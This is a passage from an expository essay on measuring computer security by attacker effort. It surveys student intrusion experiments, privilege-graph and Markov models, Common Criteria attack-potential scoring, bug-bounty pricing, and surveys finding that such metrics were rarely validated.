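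The three-phase model can hide pairs that never break in. Such a pair may never have left the learning phase, so an analyst could exclude all its hours when estimating the rate for standard attacks. That is a valid way to describe the standard-attack phase, but the result then applies only to attackers who reach it.

### When the standard attacks run out

Suppose a system has six weaknesses that standard attacks can exploit, and an attacker spends 80 hours on it. The numbers here are invented.

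| Phase | Hours spent | Hazard rate per hour | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 12 | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Standard attacks | 24 | 0.25 | 6 |
| Innovative attacks | 44 | 0.005 | 0.22 |

In the standard phase, a breach takes four hours on average. An innovative breach takes 200 hours of effort on average, so the attacker has about a 20% chance of achieving even one in the last 44 hours. Extrapolating the standard-phase rate would wrongly predict eleven more breaches in that time.

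A second system might be identical except that an innovative breach takes 2,000 hours on average. The attacker's chance of one in the last 44 hours is then about 2%. The standard phase is the same on both systems, with six breaches at four hours each, so an estimate from that phase cannot distinguish them. But if the owners repair all six weaknesses, one system will withstand ten times as much further attack as the other.

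The hours without a breach contain some of the missing information. If twelve attackers each spent 44 hours on innovative attacks, a total of 528 hours, the chance that none of them succeeded would be about 7% on the first system and 77% on the second. An experiment with no innovative breaches would therefore favour the second system, though it could not distinguish a true mean of 2,000 hours from one of 20,000. This inference requires careful records of the unsuccessful hours, which students have the least reason to report.

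The innovative phase is often the one that matters to owners, because a well-run system has closed the standard ways in and a determined attacker will have to start by finding new ones. The owner of a poorly maintained system can learn from the standard phase's mean time how quickly ordinary users could get in, but would probably do better to spend the money on repairs than on measurement.

In his later framework paper, Jonsson criticised a security index that Soh and Dillon calculated in 1993 for intrusion-tolerant systems, because it treated breaches as exponentially distributed, "which in general is not true". This agrees with the three-phase model, in which breaches are exponentially distributed only in the middle phase.

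Later modellers used only some of the phases. *Modeling system integrity of a security critical system using Colored Petri Nets* (Houmb and Sallhammar, 2005) presents a simulation in which a weakness lies idle until an attacker discovers it and knows enough to start an attack, which then takes a further random time to succeed. Houmb and Sallhammar suggested modelling the first delay as the learning phase and the second as the standard attack phase. They included no delay for the innovative phase, although an attacker facing a system without known weaknesses would spend most of her effort there.

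## Calculating effort from a model of the system

A student experiment takes weeks, and its result applies to one system as it was configured at the time. Researchers at LAAS, the Toulouse laboratory that had also taken part in PDCS, tried calculating the effort instead. They listed a system's known weaknesses, judged how hard each one was to exploit, and worked out the average effort an attacker would need to reach something worth protecting. A program could repeat the calculation every day.

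They wanted to help administrators, who cannot remove every weakness because users find many of them convenient. With a measure of the whole system's security, administrators could identify the few changes that would help most, and might persuade users with unimportant files that their habits endanger other people's files.

### The privilege graph

Dacier and Deswarte introduced the underlying model in *Privilege Graph* (1994) to find out which transfers of access rights could make a system unsafe. Each node in the graph is a set of privileges, such as everything one user or group may do. An arc from node X to node Y means that someone with X's privileges can get Y's.

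Some arcs represent flaws, such as a password that is easy to guess, while others represent features. Suppose Anna lets Ben into her account so he can do work for her, and Ben does the same for Carl. Carl can now reach Anna's account through Ben's, although she never agreed to trust him. The graph shows this path, which someone checking the accounts one at a time would miss.

The analyst marks some nodes as targets, such as the superuser, who controls the whole machine. Other nodes are marked as possible attackers, such as an "insider" with the minimum privileges of any registered user. A breach is possible if a path leads from an attacker to a target. Most real systems have such a path, because anyone can guess any password with enough luck. The analyst needs to know how much effort the path takes, so each arc also needs a weight.

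In *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security*, Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche (1996) proposed two weights, one for effort and one for time, because a Trojan horse may take little effort but a long wait. They thought the times could come from statistics on users' habits, which intrusion detection tools already collected. They suggested that experts rate the effort of attacks on a four-level scale.

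They compared the graph to a maze whose rooms have transparent doors with locks of varying quality. The attacker can see into the next rooms but does not know the whole layout, and she can work on other locks while she waits for one to give way. From the maze they drew three properties that any sensible measure should have: security should rise if the paths to the target get longer, it should fall if there are more of them, and the shortest path should matter most.

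### Mean effort to reach a target

The model gives each attack a constant success rate $\lambda$, so the attack takes $1/\lambda$ on average. Dacier and colleagues chose this form because the results agreed with the maze and the mathematics was manageable, but neither reason is evidence about attackers. Jonsson and Olovsson reported exponentially distributed times for the phase in which students used known methods. This offers a little support for the constant rate, since a privilege graph contains only known weaknesses.

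The analyst must also decide how the attacker chooses her next step. She might simply take the shortest path, but Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, rejected this idea. To draw the whole graph she would need all the privileges in it, and then she would have no reason to attack. They defined two other attackers instead:

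- A memoryless attacker considers only the attacks that start from the privileges she has just gained. She never goes back to one that she passed over.
- A total-memory attacker also keeps open every option from the places she has already reached.

Neither attacker tries to gain privileges she already has or gives up before reaching the target. "Memoryless" here refers to what the attacker forgets and is unrelated to the exponential distribution's property of the same name.

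The attack then becomes a Markov model, in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. From state $j$, let $\lambda_{ji}$ be the success rate of the attack that leads to state $i$. The mean effort spent in state $j$ and the mean effort from there to the target are

$$E_j = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_{ji}}, \qquad M_j = E_j + \sum_i \lambda_{ji} E_j \, M_i$$

where $\lambda_{ji} E_j$ is the probability that the attack leading to $i$ is the one that succeeds first, and $M$ is zero at the target. Ortalo and colleagues called the result the mean effort to security failure.

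Suppose the attacker starts at A. A direct attack on the target takes ten hours on average, so its rate is 0.1 per hour. An easier attack, which gets her to B, takes one hour on average, so its rate is 1 per hour. From B, reaching the target takes another five hours on average. The two rates at A add up to 1.1 per hour, so one of the attacks succeeds after $1/1.1 = 0.91$ hours on average. She has a 91% chance of reaching B first and a 9% chance of going straight to the target.

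At B, the memoryless attacker can use only the five-hour attack. The total-memory attacker can also continue the direct attack, so her combined rate is $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$ per hour, and she needs another 3.33 hours on average.

| Attacker | Calculation | Mean effort in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path | 1 + 5 | 6 |
| Memoryless | 0.91 + 0.91 × 5 | 5.45 |
| Total memory | 0.91 + 0.91 × 3.33 | 3.94 |

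Ortalo and colleagues wanted a measure that depended only on the system, not on the number or skill of its attackers. The table shows that their measure still depends on how attackers behave. The hazard of the whole attack also changes over time, although each separate attack has a constant hazard. For the total-memory attacker, it starts at 0.1 per hour, when only the direct attack could reach the target, and climbs towards 0.3 as it becomes more likely that she has reached B. Littlewood and colleagues expected such a rise because attackers learn, but here it happens because the attacker gains privileges.

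#### When a new weakness seems to improve security

Suppose the step from B to the target takes fifty hours instead of five. Without the weakness that leads to B, the only route is the direct one, and the mean effort is ten hours. With it, the memoryless attacker will probably go to B because that step looks easy, and she then has to carry out the fifty-hour attack. Her mean effort rises to 46.4 hours, so by this measure adding a weakness has made the system more than four times as secure.

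The total-memory attacker does not have this problem, because she can still use the direct attack if she finds the step from B hard. Her mean effort falls from ten hours to 8.5. Ortalo and colleagues proved that a new path always lowers the total-memory figure, while the memoryless figure can rise or fall. They recognised that a rise looked unrealistic, but had no data on whether attackers commit to a path like this.

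They also claimed that the shortest path always contributes most to both figures, because the attacker is more likely to choose it than any other. This is wrong for the memoryless attacker, who takes the shortest path, the direct attack, only 9% of the time in the fifty-hour example.

#### Adding up rates

The formula for $E_j$ has a more basic difficulty. It adds the success rates of all the available attacks, which makes sense for time because an attacker's traps are all active at once, and the first victim to trigger one lets her in. Dacier and colleagues gave an example in which one user could get another's privileges in about two weeks, although each path between them took more than four weeks on its own.

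It makes much less sense for effort. An hour of the attacker's attention that goes to one attack does not advance another. If she divides her hours equally among the attacks open to her, two attacks each proceed at half speed. In the original example, the total-memory attacker then needs 7.9 hours and the memoryless one 6.4, while the shortest path still takes six. The order has reversed because the attacker with more options now wastes effort on the worse one. Adding a weakness could then raise the effort even for the total-memory attacker. Dacier and colleagues justified their argument for time and wrote that it also applied to effort, but it applies only to effort that counts towards several attacks at once, such as the effort of a program running unattended.

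### Thirteen months of observation

The Toulouse group tried the method on a real Unix system with about 700 users and one shared file system. Ortalo and colleagues report more than a hundred workstations, while later slides by Deswarte and Kaâniche give 300 machines. From June 1995 to the end of July 1996, the group's tools checked the system daily for 13 common types of known weakness and recorded 385 privilege graphs. The journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo and colleagues, 1999), reports nearly two years of monitoring.

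The system held no critical information, and its users cared little about security. The researchers did not ask them to fix anything, because they wanted to see how the measures behaved as the system changed naturally. They calculated the effort an insider would need to reach two targets, the superuser and the group of system administrators. For the second target they ignored the superuser's automatic access to everything, because otherwise every way to become superuser would also have counted as a way to reach the administrators' group.

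Each weakness received one of four success rates: 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 per unit of effort. The easiest attacks therefore took ten units on average and the hardest ten thousand. When a measure changed noticeably, another tool looked for the arcs that had appeared or disappeared since the day before. Ortalo and colleagues listed 45 such events, including these:

| Event | Target | New paths | Memoryless | Total memory |
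|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 1995: one user gives nearly 600 others a means of attack | Administrators | +3,445 | +108% | Too complex to calculate |
| 18 October 1995: a user leaves his account open to immediate takeover by anyone | Superuser | +2 | −8% | −27% |
| The same event | Administrators | +1 | +13% | −5% |
| 21 March 1996: several direct attacks on the superuser become possible, among other changes | Superuser | 0 | −98% | −98% |

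The October event changed the figures as the theory predicted. Opening the account lowered the total-memory figure for both targets. For the administrators' group, the memoryless figure rose, as in the fifty-hour example, because the attacker was diverted from the existing paths to a longer one. The user corrected his mistake two days later, and all four figures moved back by about the same amount.

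The August event is more worrying. On the day that one user's mistake gave hundreds of people a way in, the memoryless figure for the administrators' group doubled, as if the group had become much better protected. The total-memory figure should have fallen, but the program could not calculate it because there were too many paths. A total-memory attacker can gain privileges in any order, so the model must track every combination. Twenty accounts that she can enter independently already produce more than a million combinations.

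The March event shows why counting weaknesses or paths is not enough, because the mean effort fell by 98% while the number of paths to the superuser stayed the same. In the following weeks, the total-memory figure almost equalled the length of the shortest path, because the attacker could reach the target in a few very easy steps. It rose more than eightfold on 30 May, when the administrators closed most of the direct attacks, and fell back the next day, when the attacks became possible again.

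Ortalo and colleagues compared how well the measures worked as alarms for an administrator. The shortest path changed only three times in thirteen months, too rarely to be very useful, though knowing which weaknesses lay on it helped decide what to fix. The number of paths changed constantly, often without much effect on the effort, and hardly changed during some important events. Ordinary scanning tools, which list weaknesses by severity, had the same fault, because a severe weakness may not lead an attacker to anything important.

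They thought the total-memory figure behaved most plausibly. It fell after every change that weakened the system, so an administrator needed to investigate only the falls. But it was often unavailable for the administrators' group. The memoryless figure was always available and sensitive to important events, so they recommended it as a substitute, provided that the administrator examined any large change, up or down. Ortalo's *Implementation of a Distributed Security Monitoring Tool* describes a second version of the program, ESOPE, which used changes in the figures to decide when to alert administrators. This use of effort is more modest and more achievable than the one proposed in 1993.

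### Whether the figures were right

The observation tested whether the measures moved in the expected direction. It could not show whether an attacker needed 100 units of effort to reach the superuser or only ten, or whether a unit corresponded to anything. Ortalo and colleagues thought direct validation was impossible because real attacks were too rare to compare with the calculated figures, and hired test attackers might not behave like real ones. Accurate results would also require many test attacks on a stable system, but their measures were meant to track a changing one.

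The last point is strong, because their list of 45 events averages about one notable change every nine days, and the student pilot took seven weeks to gather even unreliable data on one system. But test attackers could have helped with a smaller task. The researchers could have frozen a copy of the system and timed people exploiting each of the 13 types of weakness. This would have replaced the guessed weights with measured ones, though the results would have depended on who took part.

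The weights were the weakest part of the study. Ortalo and colleagues called them "rather arbitrary" but did not consider this a serious drawback, because they were interested in changes rather than absolute values. Their reasoning holds when every rate is wrong by the same factor. If every rate is ten times too high, every mean effort is ten times too low, and the percentage changes stay the same.

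Errors in the relative weights can make a loss of security look like a gain. In the worked example, the step from B takes either five hours or fifty, which are one level apart on the study's scale. Opening the route to B lowers the memoryless figure by 45% with five hours but raises it by 364% with fifty, so misjudging one attack by one level can reverse the result. The total-memory figure falls in both cases, by 61% and 15% respectively, so it at least gets the direction right.

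Deswarte and Kaâniche later listed open problems with their own model. They asked whether it was valid in the real world, and pointed out that its two attackers were extremes and that real ones presumably fell somewhere in between. They repeated that the weights were arbitrary, and noted that the model did not account for attackers' tenacity, collusion between them, or how often attacks occurred. "We need real data!" they wrote. They hoped honeypots would show how attackers behave and which weaknesses they combine, but did not expect honeypots to provide plausible attack rates or distributions of effort.

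Tenacity matters because the model assumes that an attacker who spends enough effort will eventually succeed if any path exists, but some of the students never got in. Collusion would also change the figures, because two insiders who pool their privileges start from two nodes.

The model also includes only the weaknesses that the tools can find. If they find no path to the target, the calculated mean effort is infinite, even though an attacker might still discover a weakness outside the thirteen types they check for. The calculation covers the standard attacks in Jonsson and Olovsson's three phases but not the innovative ones, so it suits an open system like the one in Toulouse better than a well-maintained one.

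The graph can also describe systems other than computers. *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization* applied it to a rural bank branch with around 30 employees. The privileges included access to the safe and authority to grant loans, and one of the weaknesses was employees' trust in one another. For the weights, the paper pointed to a European evaluation manual that judged an attack by the expertise, collusion, time and equipment it required. Such judgements are easier to defend than an arbitrary number, but someone still has to combine the four factors into one weight.

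### Models that went back to time

Most later modellers kept the Markov approach but calculated the mean time to a breach. Many of them studied intrusion-tolerant systems, which are designed to keep working correctly after an attacker has got into part of them. *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes of intrusion tolerant systems* (Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues, 2004) models both the attacker's progress and the system's response. Security failure is an absorbing state in the model, meaning one the system never leaves, and the measure is the mean time to reach it. The paper also calculates the probability of each type of failure, such as a loss of confidentiality or of availability. It calls the measure the "mean time (or effort) to security failure", as though time and effort were interchangeable.

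Attacker effort and elapsed time are not interchangeable once the system can respond. Suppose an attacker takes ten days on average to get into part of a system. Each intrusion then lasts about a day, with a 90% chance that the system expels her and a 10% chance that she causes a failure. Failure takes ten intrusions on average, at eleven days each, so the mean time to failure is 110 days. If the system expelled intruders twice as fast, the mean would rise to 200 days.

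But if attackers got in every hundred days because fewer people were trying, the mean time would rise to 1,010 days for the same system. Littlewood and colleagues had proposed measuring effort instead of time to avoid this problem. Models of this kind also need estimates of the rates of attack, detection and recovery. Modellers can use sensitivity analysis to see how much the result changes when an estimate is wrong. In the example, raising the chance of expelling an intruder from 90% to 95%, with everything else the same, doubles the mean time to 220 days.

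*Quantitative Security Evaluation of Intrusion Tolerant Systems with Markovian Arrivals* (Zheng, Okamura and colleagues, 2021) calculates the time to security failure for systems built from virtual machines, with a model that allows attacks to come in bursts instead of at a steady average rate. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) treats the defender's responses, such as stopping a process that the intruder depends on, as choices to optimise, so the mean time to failure depends on the defender's policy as well as on the system and the attackers.

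#### Time to compromise

Miles McQueen and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory wanted to estimate how much a set of improvements would reduce the risk to industrial control systems, which run equipment such as pumps and power lines. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) models an attack on one component as a combination of three random processes, each representing something the attacker does to exploit a weakness. The estimated time to compromise depends on how many known vulnerabilities the component has and how skilled the attacker is. An analyst can count known vulnerabilities without running an experiment, so the method takes much less work than anything the Chalmers researchers tried.

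They applied it to a control system before and after a set of security improvements. The improvements removed 86% of the vulnerabilities, but the easiest route for an attacker passed through a component that had lost only 42% of its own. The time to compromise that component rose by 13% to 30%, depending on the attacker's skill, so an administrator who looked only at the 86% would have greatly overestimated the benefit. *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006) set out the whole method with a "compromise graph", whose nodes are stages of an attack instead of sets of privileges.

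Unlike a weight chosen by hand, a vulnerability count is an observation, but it is only indirect evidence of how long an attacker needs. Ten obscure vulnerabilities may help an attacker less than one well-known one, and the count leaves out unreported ones. *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* later revised the measure to correct its mathematical and methodological shortcomings.

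The student experiments had produced times for real attacks, but the models made little direct use of them. The Toulouse weights did not come from the student data, even though the Toulouse and Chalmers groups belonged to the same European project. Houmb and Sallhammar used two of the Chalmers phases in their simulation but gave no values for its delays. They expected users of the model to estimate most of the delays from empirical data, expert opinion or both, and left a worked example for later.

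#### Attackers with preferences

The attackers in all these models care only about how quickly an attack succeeds. ADVISE (Adversary View Security Evaluation) instead simulates an attacker who weighs the cost of each step, the potential gain and the risk of detection. It thus includes some of the reward that Littlewood and colleagues described but left out of their mathematics.

Suppose that one route into a company takes ten hours and carries a 50% risk of getting caught, while another takes forty hours and carries a 5% risk. An outsider who values her time at £50 an hour and would lose £1,000 if caught expects the quick route to cost her £1,000 and the slow one £2,050, so she takes the quick one. An employee who values her time at the same rate but would lose £50,000 if caught expects costs of £25,500 and £4,500, so she takes the slow one. The outsider therefore spends ten hours on the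 attack and the employee forty, although the employee is no less skilled.

A privilege graph would predict that both attackers take the quick route most of the time. Simulating their preferences is more realistic, but the analyst must then describe the attacker as well as the system, and guesses about what an unknown person fears are even less reliable than guesses about how long a password will last.

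## Effort expressed as a rating or a price

Anyone building these models must judge how hard each attack is, and the pilot study with students had already shown that hours alone are not an adequate measure. Product evaluators and economists each found a way to rate an attack with a single number without first agreeing on a unit of effort. Evaluators assign points for each resource the attack requires and add them up. Economists look for the payment that would persuade someone to find a new weakness and hand it over.

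### Points for an attack

The Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book, are a standard for evaluating the security of products. CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the evaluators' manual from the standard's maintenance board, has them rate the "attack potential" that an attack requires. They score five factors:

| Factor | Points |
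|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 3 more per month, to 13 at four months; 15 for five, 17 for six and 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
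| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the search for the weakness to the finished attack, so it includes the weeks an attacker spends studying her own copy. Knowledge of the product is restricted if the developer shares it under a confidentiality agreement, and critical if only a few individuals have it. The window of opportunity depends on how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many specimens she uses up. It is rated easy if she needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten specimens. If the available window is too short, the attack cannot succeed in that environment and receives no score.

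The total places the attack in a class:

| Total | Attack potential required |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate |
| 20–24 | High |
| 25 or more | Beyond High |

Suppose an expert studies an electronic door lock using a manual that the maker shares only under a confidentiality agreement. With ordinary equipment, she takes three weeks to find a weakness and develop an attack, including two days of access to a lock. Her attack scores 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 4 for window of opportunity, a total of 17, which is Moderate. The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, each requiring a product to resist attackers up to a certain class. This lock could still pass at the lowest three levels but would fail at the top two.

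The same total can describe a very different attack. A layman who needs six months, with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment, also scores 17. The table therefore contains the exchange rates that the organisers of the student pilot could not find. Between one month and four, each extra month adds three points, so an expert's six points equal about two months. An expert who needs a week scores 7, the same as a layman who needs two months. An expert who needs two months scores 13, the same as a layman who needs four. An expert's time therefore counts for nearly nine times a layman's in the shorter attack, but only twice as much in the longer one.

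Those rates may be reasonable, but they come from judgement. CCMB acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for a particular technology. Some fields have their own rules, such as *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The points above date from November 2022. A revised edition of the same methodology, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), changed the annex on vulnerability assessment from guidance to a requirement. CCUF (2026), a forum for users of the Common Criteria, reports that standards bodies are also working on applying attack potential to deep learning.

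#### A class without a probability

CCMB works through an example in which the chance of success is easy to calculate. A terminal accepts pass numbers of at least four digits, under rules that leave 5,026 possible four-digit numbers. A limit on failed attempts allows an attacker 60 guesses an hour. If every number is equally likely, she needs about 42 hours on average, has a 29% chance of getting in within a day, and is certain to get in within 84 hours. CCMB reduces these figures to a total of 1 point.

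Even that total is doubtful, because several days of work and easy access should each earn a point. CCMB also describes an attack with 1 point as below Basic, although Basic starts at zero in its table. A bigger problem is that the 29% cannot be recovered from the score. An owner who expects an attacker to try for one day could have used that figure. He also cannot calculate the chance of surviving a year with 260 hours of attack just by knowing that his lock resists Enhanced-Basic attackers.

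The points are not an ordinary scale of effort either. An attack with 20 points is not twice as hard as one with 10, and a 19-point attack is in the same class as a 14-point one even though it is closer to a 20-point attack. CCMB leaves luck out of the basic model but lets the evaluator cite an unlikely coincidence as grounds for a different rating. It also warns that several weaknesses that each seem hard to exploit may together justify a lower rating, because one can make another easier to exploit, and the evaluator has to judge how much lower.

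The table usefully makes the evaluator consider money, skill, access and preparation, which the student time sheets largely left out. It also sets a clear criterion for failure, since a product fails if even one successful attack scores below the required total.

### The price of a new weakness

Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed using a market to measure a system's security. He defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He wanted software companies to compete on this number because buyers could not tell which product was more secure, which left companies little reason to invest in security.

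The cost to break is an expected cost, so it accounts for failed attempts. Suppose one tester charges $50 an hour and has a 10% chance of finding a weakness in 20 hours. Each attempt costs $1,000 and one in ten succeeds, so she needs a reward of $10,000 to break even. A more skilled tester charges $200 an hour and has a 50% chance of success in ten hours. Each attempt costs $2,000, so she breaks even at $4,000. If nobody can do it more cheaply, the cost to break is $4,000. The owner does not need to know either tester's skill, hours or odds, because the lowest reward each will accept already reflects all three.

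A company can find an upper limit on the cost to break a rival's product by offering a reward for the first working exploit (a program or method that uses a vulnerability). If someone sells one for $5,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price, so the rival's cost to break is at most $5,000. For its own product, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. If they stop at a reward of $10,000, it can claim that its cost to break is at least $10,000 and that its product is stronger than the rival's. The comparison holds only until the rival repairs the flaw, so Schechter wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase without revealing the flaw.

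A lack of reports is good evidence for the lower limit only if capable testers knew about the bounty, believed the company would pay, and had no better-paid work. A bounty that nobody has heard of can go ten years without a report.

#### Rewards that rise until someone sells

A company that starts with a high reward may pay far too much for many weaknesses that are easy to find. Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. Suppose three testers could find the same weakness at expected costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $9,000. The first makes a profit once the reward passes $3,000. She would like to wait for more, but once the reward passes $5,000, the second tester may report the weakness first, so the sale should happen somewhere between $3,000 and $5,000. The company then repairs the weakness, and the reward starts to rise again for the next one.

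The selling price thus depends on competition as well as on the system. If the second tester dropped out, the first could wait until the price reached nearly $9,000, although neither the software nor her own cost had changed. A reward program for obscure software may produce high prices simply because few people understand the software. Prices can also be misleadingly low. Someone who stumbles on a weakness during other work has no search costs to recover and may report it for $500, which makes the system look weaker than a deliberate search would show.

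Unlike the security function, an average cost also doesn't distinguish a reliable attack from one that rarely works. One system might fall to an attack that costs $4,000 and always works, and another to an attack that costs $40 and has a 1% chance of working on each independent attempt. The expected cost of a breach is $4,000 in both cases. But if a thousand vandals spend $40 each, they will never breach the first system and will breach the second about ten times.

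#### Published prices

Schechter's example of a standing reward was RSA's offer of up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its cryptosystem. He thought the reward put a reassuring lower limit on the cost of breaking the cryptosystem. The limit is loose, because the known attacks on a long key cost vastly more than any prize.

The price of an ordinary software weakness is harder to learn. *The Market Price of a Vulnerability*, a Financial Cryptography blog post of 7 February 2006, cited a security researcher who said Russian hackers had sold an exploit for a flaw in the Windows Metafile image format for $4,000. The post treated the price as a measure of the strength of security and credited Schechter's thesis with the term "market price of vulnerability".

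But the hackers sold the exploit to anyone who had the cash, so $4,000 was the price of one copy and could be far below the cost of finding the flaw. Ten sales would have earned them $40,000. Buyers could also use their copies many times, and at 10,000 machines the price comes to 40 cents a machine. Schechter had noted in a footnote that a cost to break of $1,000 is enough to protect $100 only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The $4,000 price is also twenty years old and a poor guide to prices in 2026.

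Some published costs are estimates not based on a sale, so even in dollars they have more in common with an evaluator's points than with a market price. Wollenweber (2008), writing on the security mailing list Dailydave, described one such estimate by the security company Immunity as roughly what an adversary might pay a talented group to develop an exploit. He had seen government analysts do similar work and thought the relative values mattered more than the actual numbers, because they showed which components needed more protection. Ortalo and colleagues defended the arbitrary weights in their privilege graphs in much the same way.

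Even an accurate price does not measure how much attack a system will face. *Economics of Software Security* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005), a summary by Schechter and three Harvard colleagues, separated the strength of software from the risk of running it, which also depends on the number of potential adversaries and their incentives. Littlewood and colleagues had already made the same distinction between a system's resistance and the attack it will meet.

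### The two measures on difficult cases

Publishing an attack changes its rating at once. If someone releases a program that opens the door lock within an hour, a layman can use it with public information, and the total falls from 17 to 1. Someone still has to notice that the old score is out of date. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) asks evaluators to search the public vulnerability databases again if at least 30 days have passed between the first search and the final version of the report. This helps before certification, but it doesn't catch attacks published afterward.

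A bounty pays for new flaws, so it can miss a published one. If a system's owner has not fixed a published flaw, the reward for an unknown one may still be $10,000 even though anyone can break in for free. Schechter's definition handles this correctly, because the cheapest attack is then free. He allowed a company to claim the lower limit only if it had fixed every known vulnerability. A customer who has not installed the fix cannot rely on the company's figure.

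Buyers of an exploit usually cannot inspect it first, since a buyer who has seen how it works may no longer need to pay. Suppose half the exploits for sale are worthless and a working one is worth $10,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $5,000, so a seller who spent $7,000 on a working one will keep it. An observer might mistake the $5,000 for the cost of a breach, or see few sales and wrongly conclude that the system is strong. A software company with a good reputation can avoid most of this problem by checking a tester's report before paying, though the tester then has to trust it to pay.

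Evaluators do not have this difficulty, because they have the product and can try the attack. People who rely on the rating face a similar difficulty, because they see the class and must trust the judgements behind it. CCMB allows evaluators to estimate the effort of an attack without carrying it out in full. If a second evaluator thought that a merely proficient attacker with public information could have broken the lock, the total would fall from 17 to 11, and the class from Moderate to Enhanced-Basic.

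Law and conscience also distort prices more than they distort ratings. A tester might report a flaw to the software company for $5,000 and refuse to sell it to a criminal for $50,000. Schechter's upper limit fails in this case, because a criminal could not have bought the exploit at the price the company paid. His lower limit has a similar weakness because it assumes that finders will sell to whoever pays more. He expected resale to help, since a buyer who paid a finder less than the company's reward could report the flaw and keep the difference, provided that the company accepted anonymous reports. This works only if some buyer would rather collect the reward than use the exploit.

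Other people avoid the market because they fear prosecution. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Economics of Vulnerabilities* (2006) said that legal threats and uncertainties would probably make such a market hard to run and hard to take price data from, though this might be correctable. Ryan Russell, a reader, replied that he could already sell a vulnerability in a dozen places, at least two of them "legit". Both may be right, because prices in a busy market can still reflect the sellers' legal risk as much as the difficulty of their work. Evaluators work with permission, so their scores do not depend on who is willing to sell.

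Neither measure deals well with an attacker who has unusual motives. A weakness in software that runs on millions of computers attracts many buyers, but one that is equally hard to find in a single hospital's records system may attract none. Its market price could be close to zero, even though a former employee with a grudge might gladly spend the weeks needed to find it. Schechter said that his rule that a cost of $1,000 protects $100 applies to an adversary who seeks financial gain.

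CCMB discusses motivation at length but gives it no points. It says that, except at the extremes, the probability of an attack is difficult to derive from motivation, and that the value of an asset is subjective. Developers instead take motivation into account when they choose how strong an attacker the product must resist. A lack of interest from thieves therefore does not lower the hospital's rating, which is an advantage over the price. But whoever chooses the level still has to think of the former employee and guess how many months she would be prepared to spend.

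## Why effort-based models stalled

Attack ratings and bounties came into use without anyone first measuring the distribution of effort to breach, which was the basic task in the 1993 proposal. Researchers were still publishing models of intrusion-tolerant systems in the 2020s, but testing had stalled. They rarely timed attackers and then checked whether the result predicted breaches by other attackers or on another system, and no measure of this kind became standard practice.

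### What the surveys found

In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, Verendel (2009) surveyed attempts to measure security published between 1981 and 2008. The survey came from Chalmers, where students had attacked working systems in the 1990s. According to Miani, Zarpelão and Mendes (2015), in *An Investigation About the Absence of Validation on Security Quantification Methods*, Verendel covered 90 works and found that only a minority used empirical validation. He called the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear" and could not tell what valid results existed for operational security.

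Three assumptions recurred in the models, usually without evidence: that events are independent, that a system stays the same over time or from one environment to another, and that its security follows simply from a description of its parts. All three are reasonable for mechanical parts such as fuel pumps. Where researchers did use real data, they mostly showed that a method could be applied, not that its numbers described security. The Toulouse study, for example, produced a figure for effort every day but never compared one with an attack.

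The exception was research on vulnerabilities, the only area where Verendel found convincing empirical results. This is probably because vulnerabilities are better recorded than attacks. A reported vulnerability has a date and belongs to a particular product, so a researcher who forecasts next year's number of reports can later check the forecast against the actual count.

Verendel called quantified security a weak hypothesis because nobody had properly tested the methods or compared them with one another on the same data. He did not conclude that measuring security was impossible. Shostack recommended the survey in a blog post, *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, where a commenter who signed as Cormac predicted that a repeat in 2019 would find many more papers and still no firm conclusion.

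The surveys published before 2019 support his view. Morrison, Moye and Williams (2014) found 346 security metrics in 63 papers. Miani and colleagues described a 2004 survey in which only one of 57 metrics had any empirical validation, and a later review of 43 works that found no empirical evidence that the metrics measured what they were supposed to. Jansen (2011) was less critical in *Research Directions in Security Metrics*, describing decades of attempts "with varying degrees of success".

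### Obstacles of cost and data

More money, more volunteers or better records would have reduced some of the obstacles, such as small samples. The pilot had 13 active attackers, and the best-known Chalmers experiment had 12 pairs. If a test ends at its tenth breach, after 1,000 attacker-hours, the estimated mean is 100 hours per breach. Even if the hazard is constant, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59 to 209 hours. Narrowing it to between 83 and 123 hours would take a hundred breaches and 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work by one person, to test a single version of a single system.

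Reliability engineers face the same statistical problem, but they can collect data much more easily. They can leave a thousand pumps running overnight, or have a computer feed a program millions of inputs. An automated attack tool can do something similar, but only for attacks somebody has already thought of.

#### Testers and real attackers

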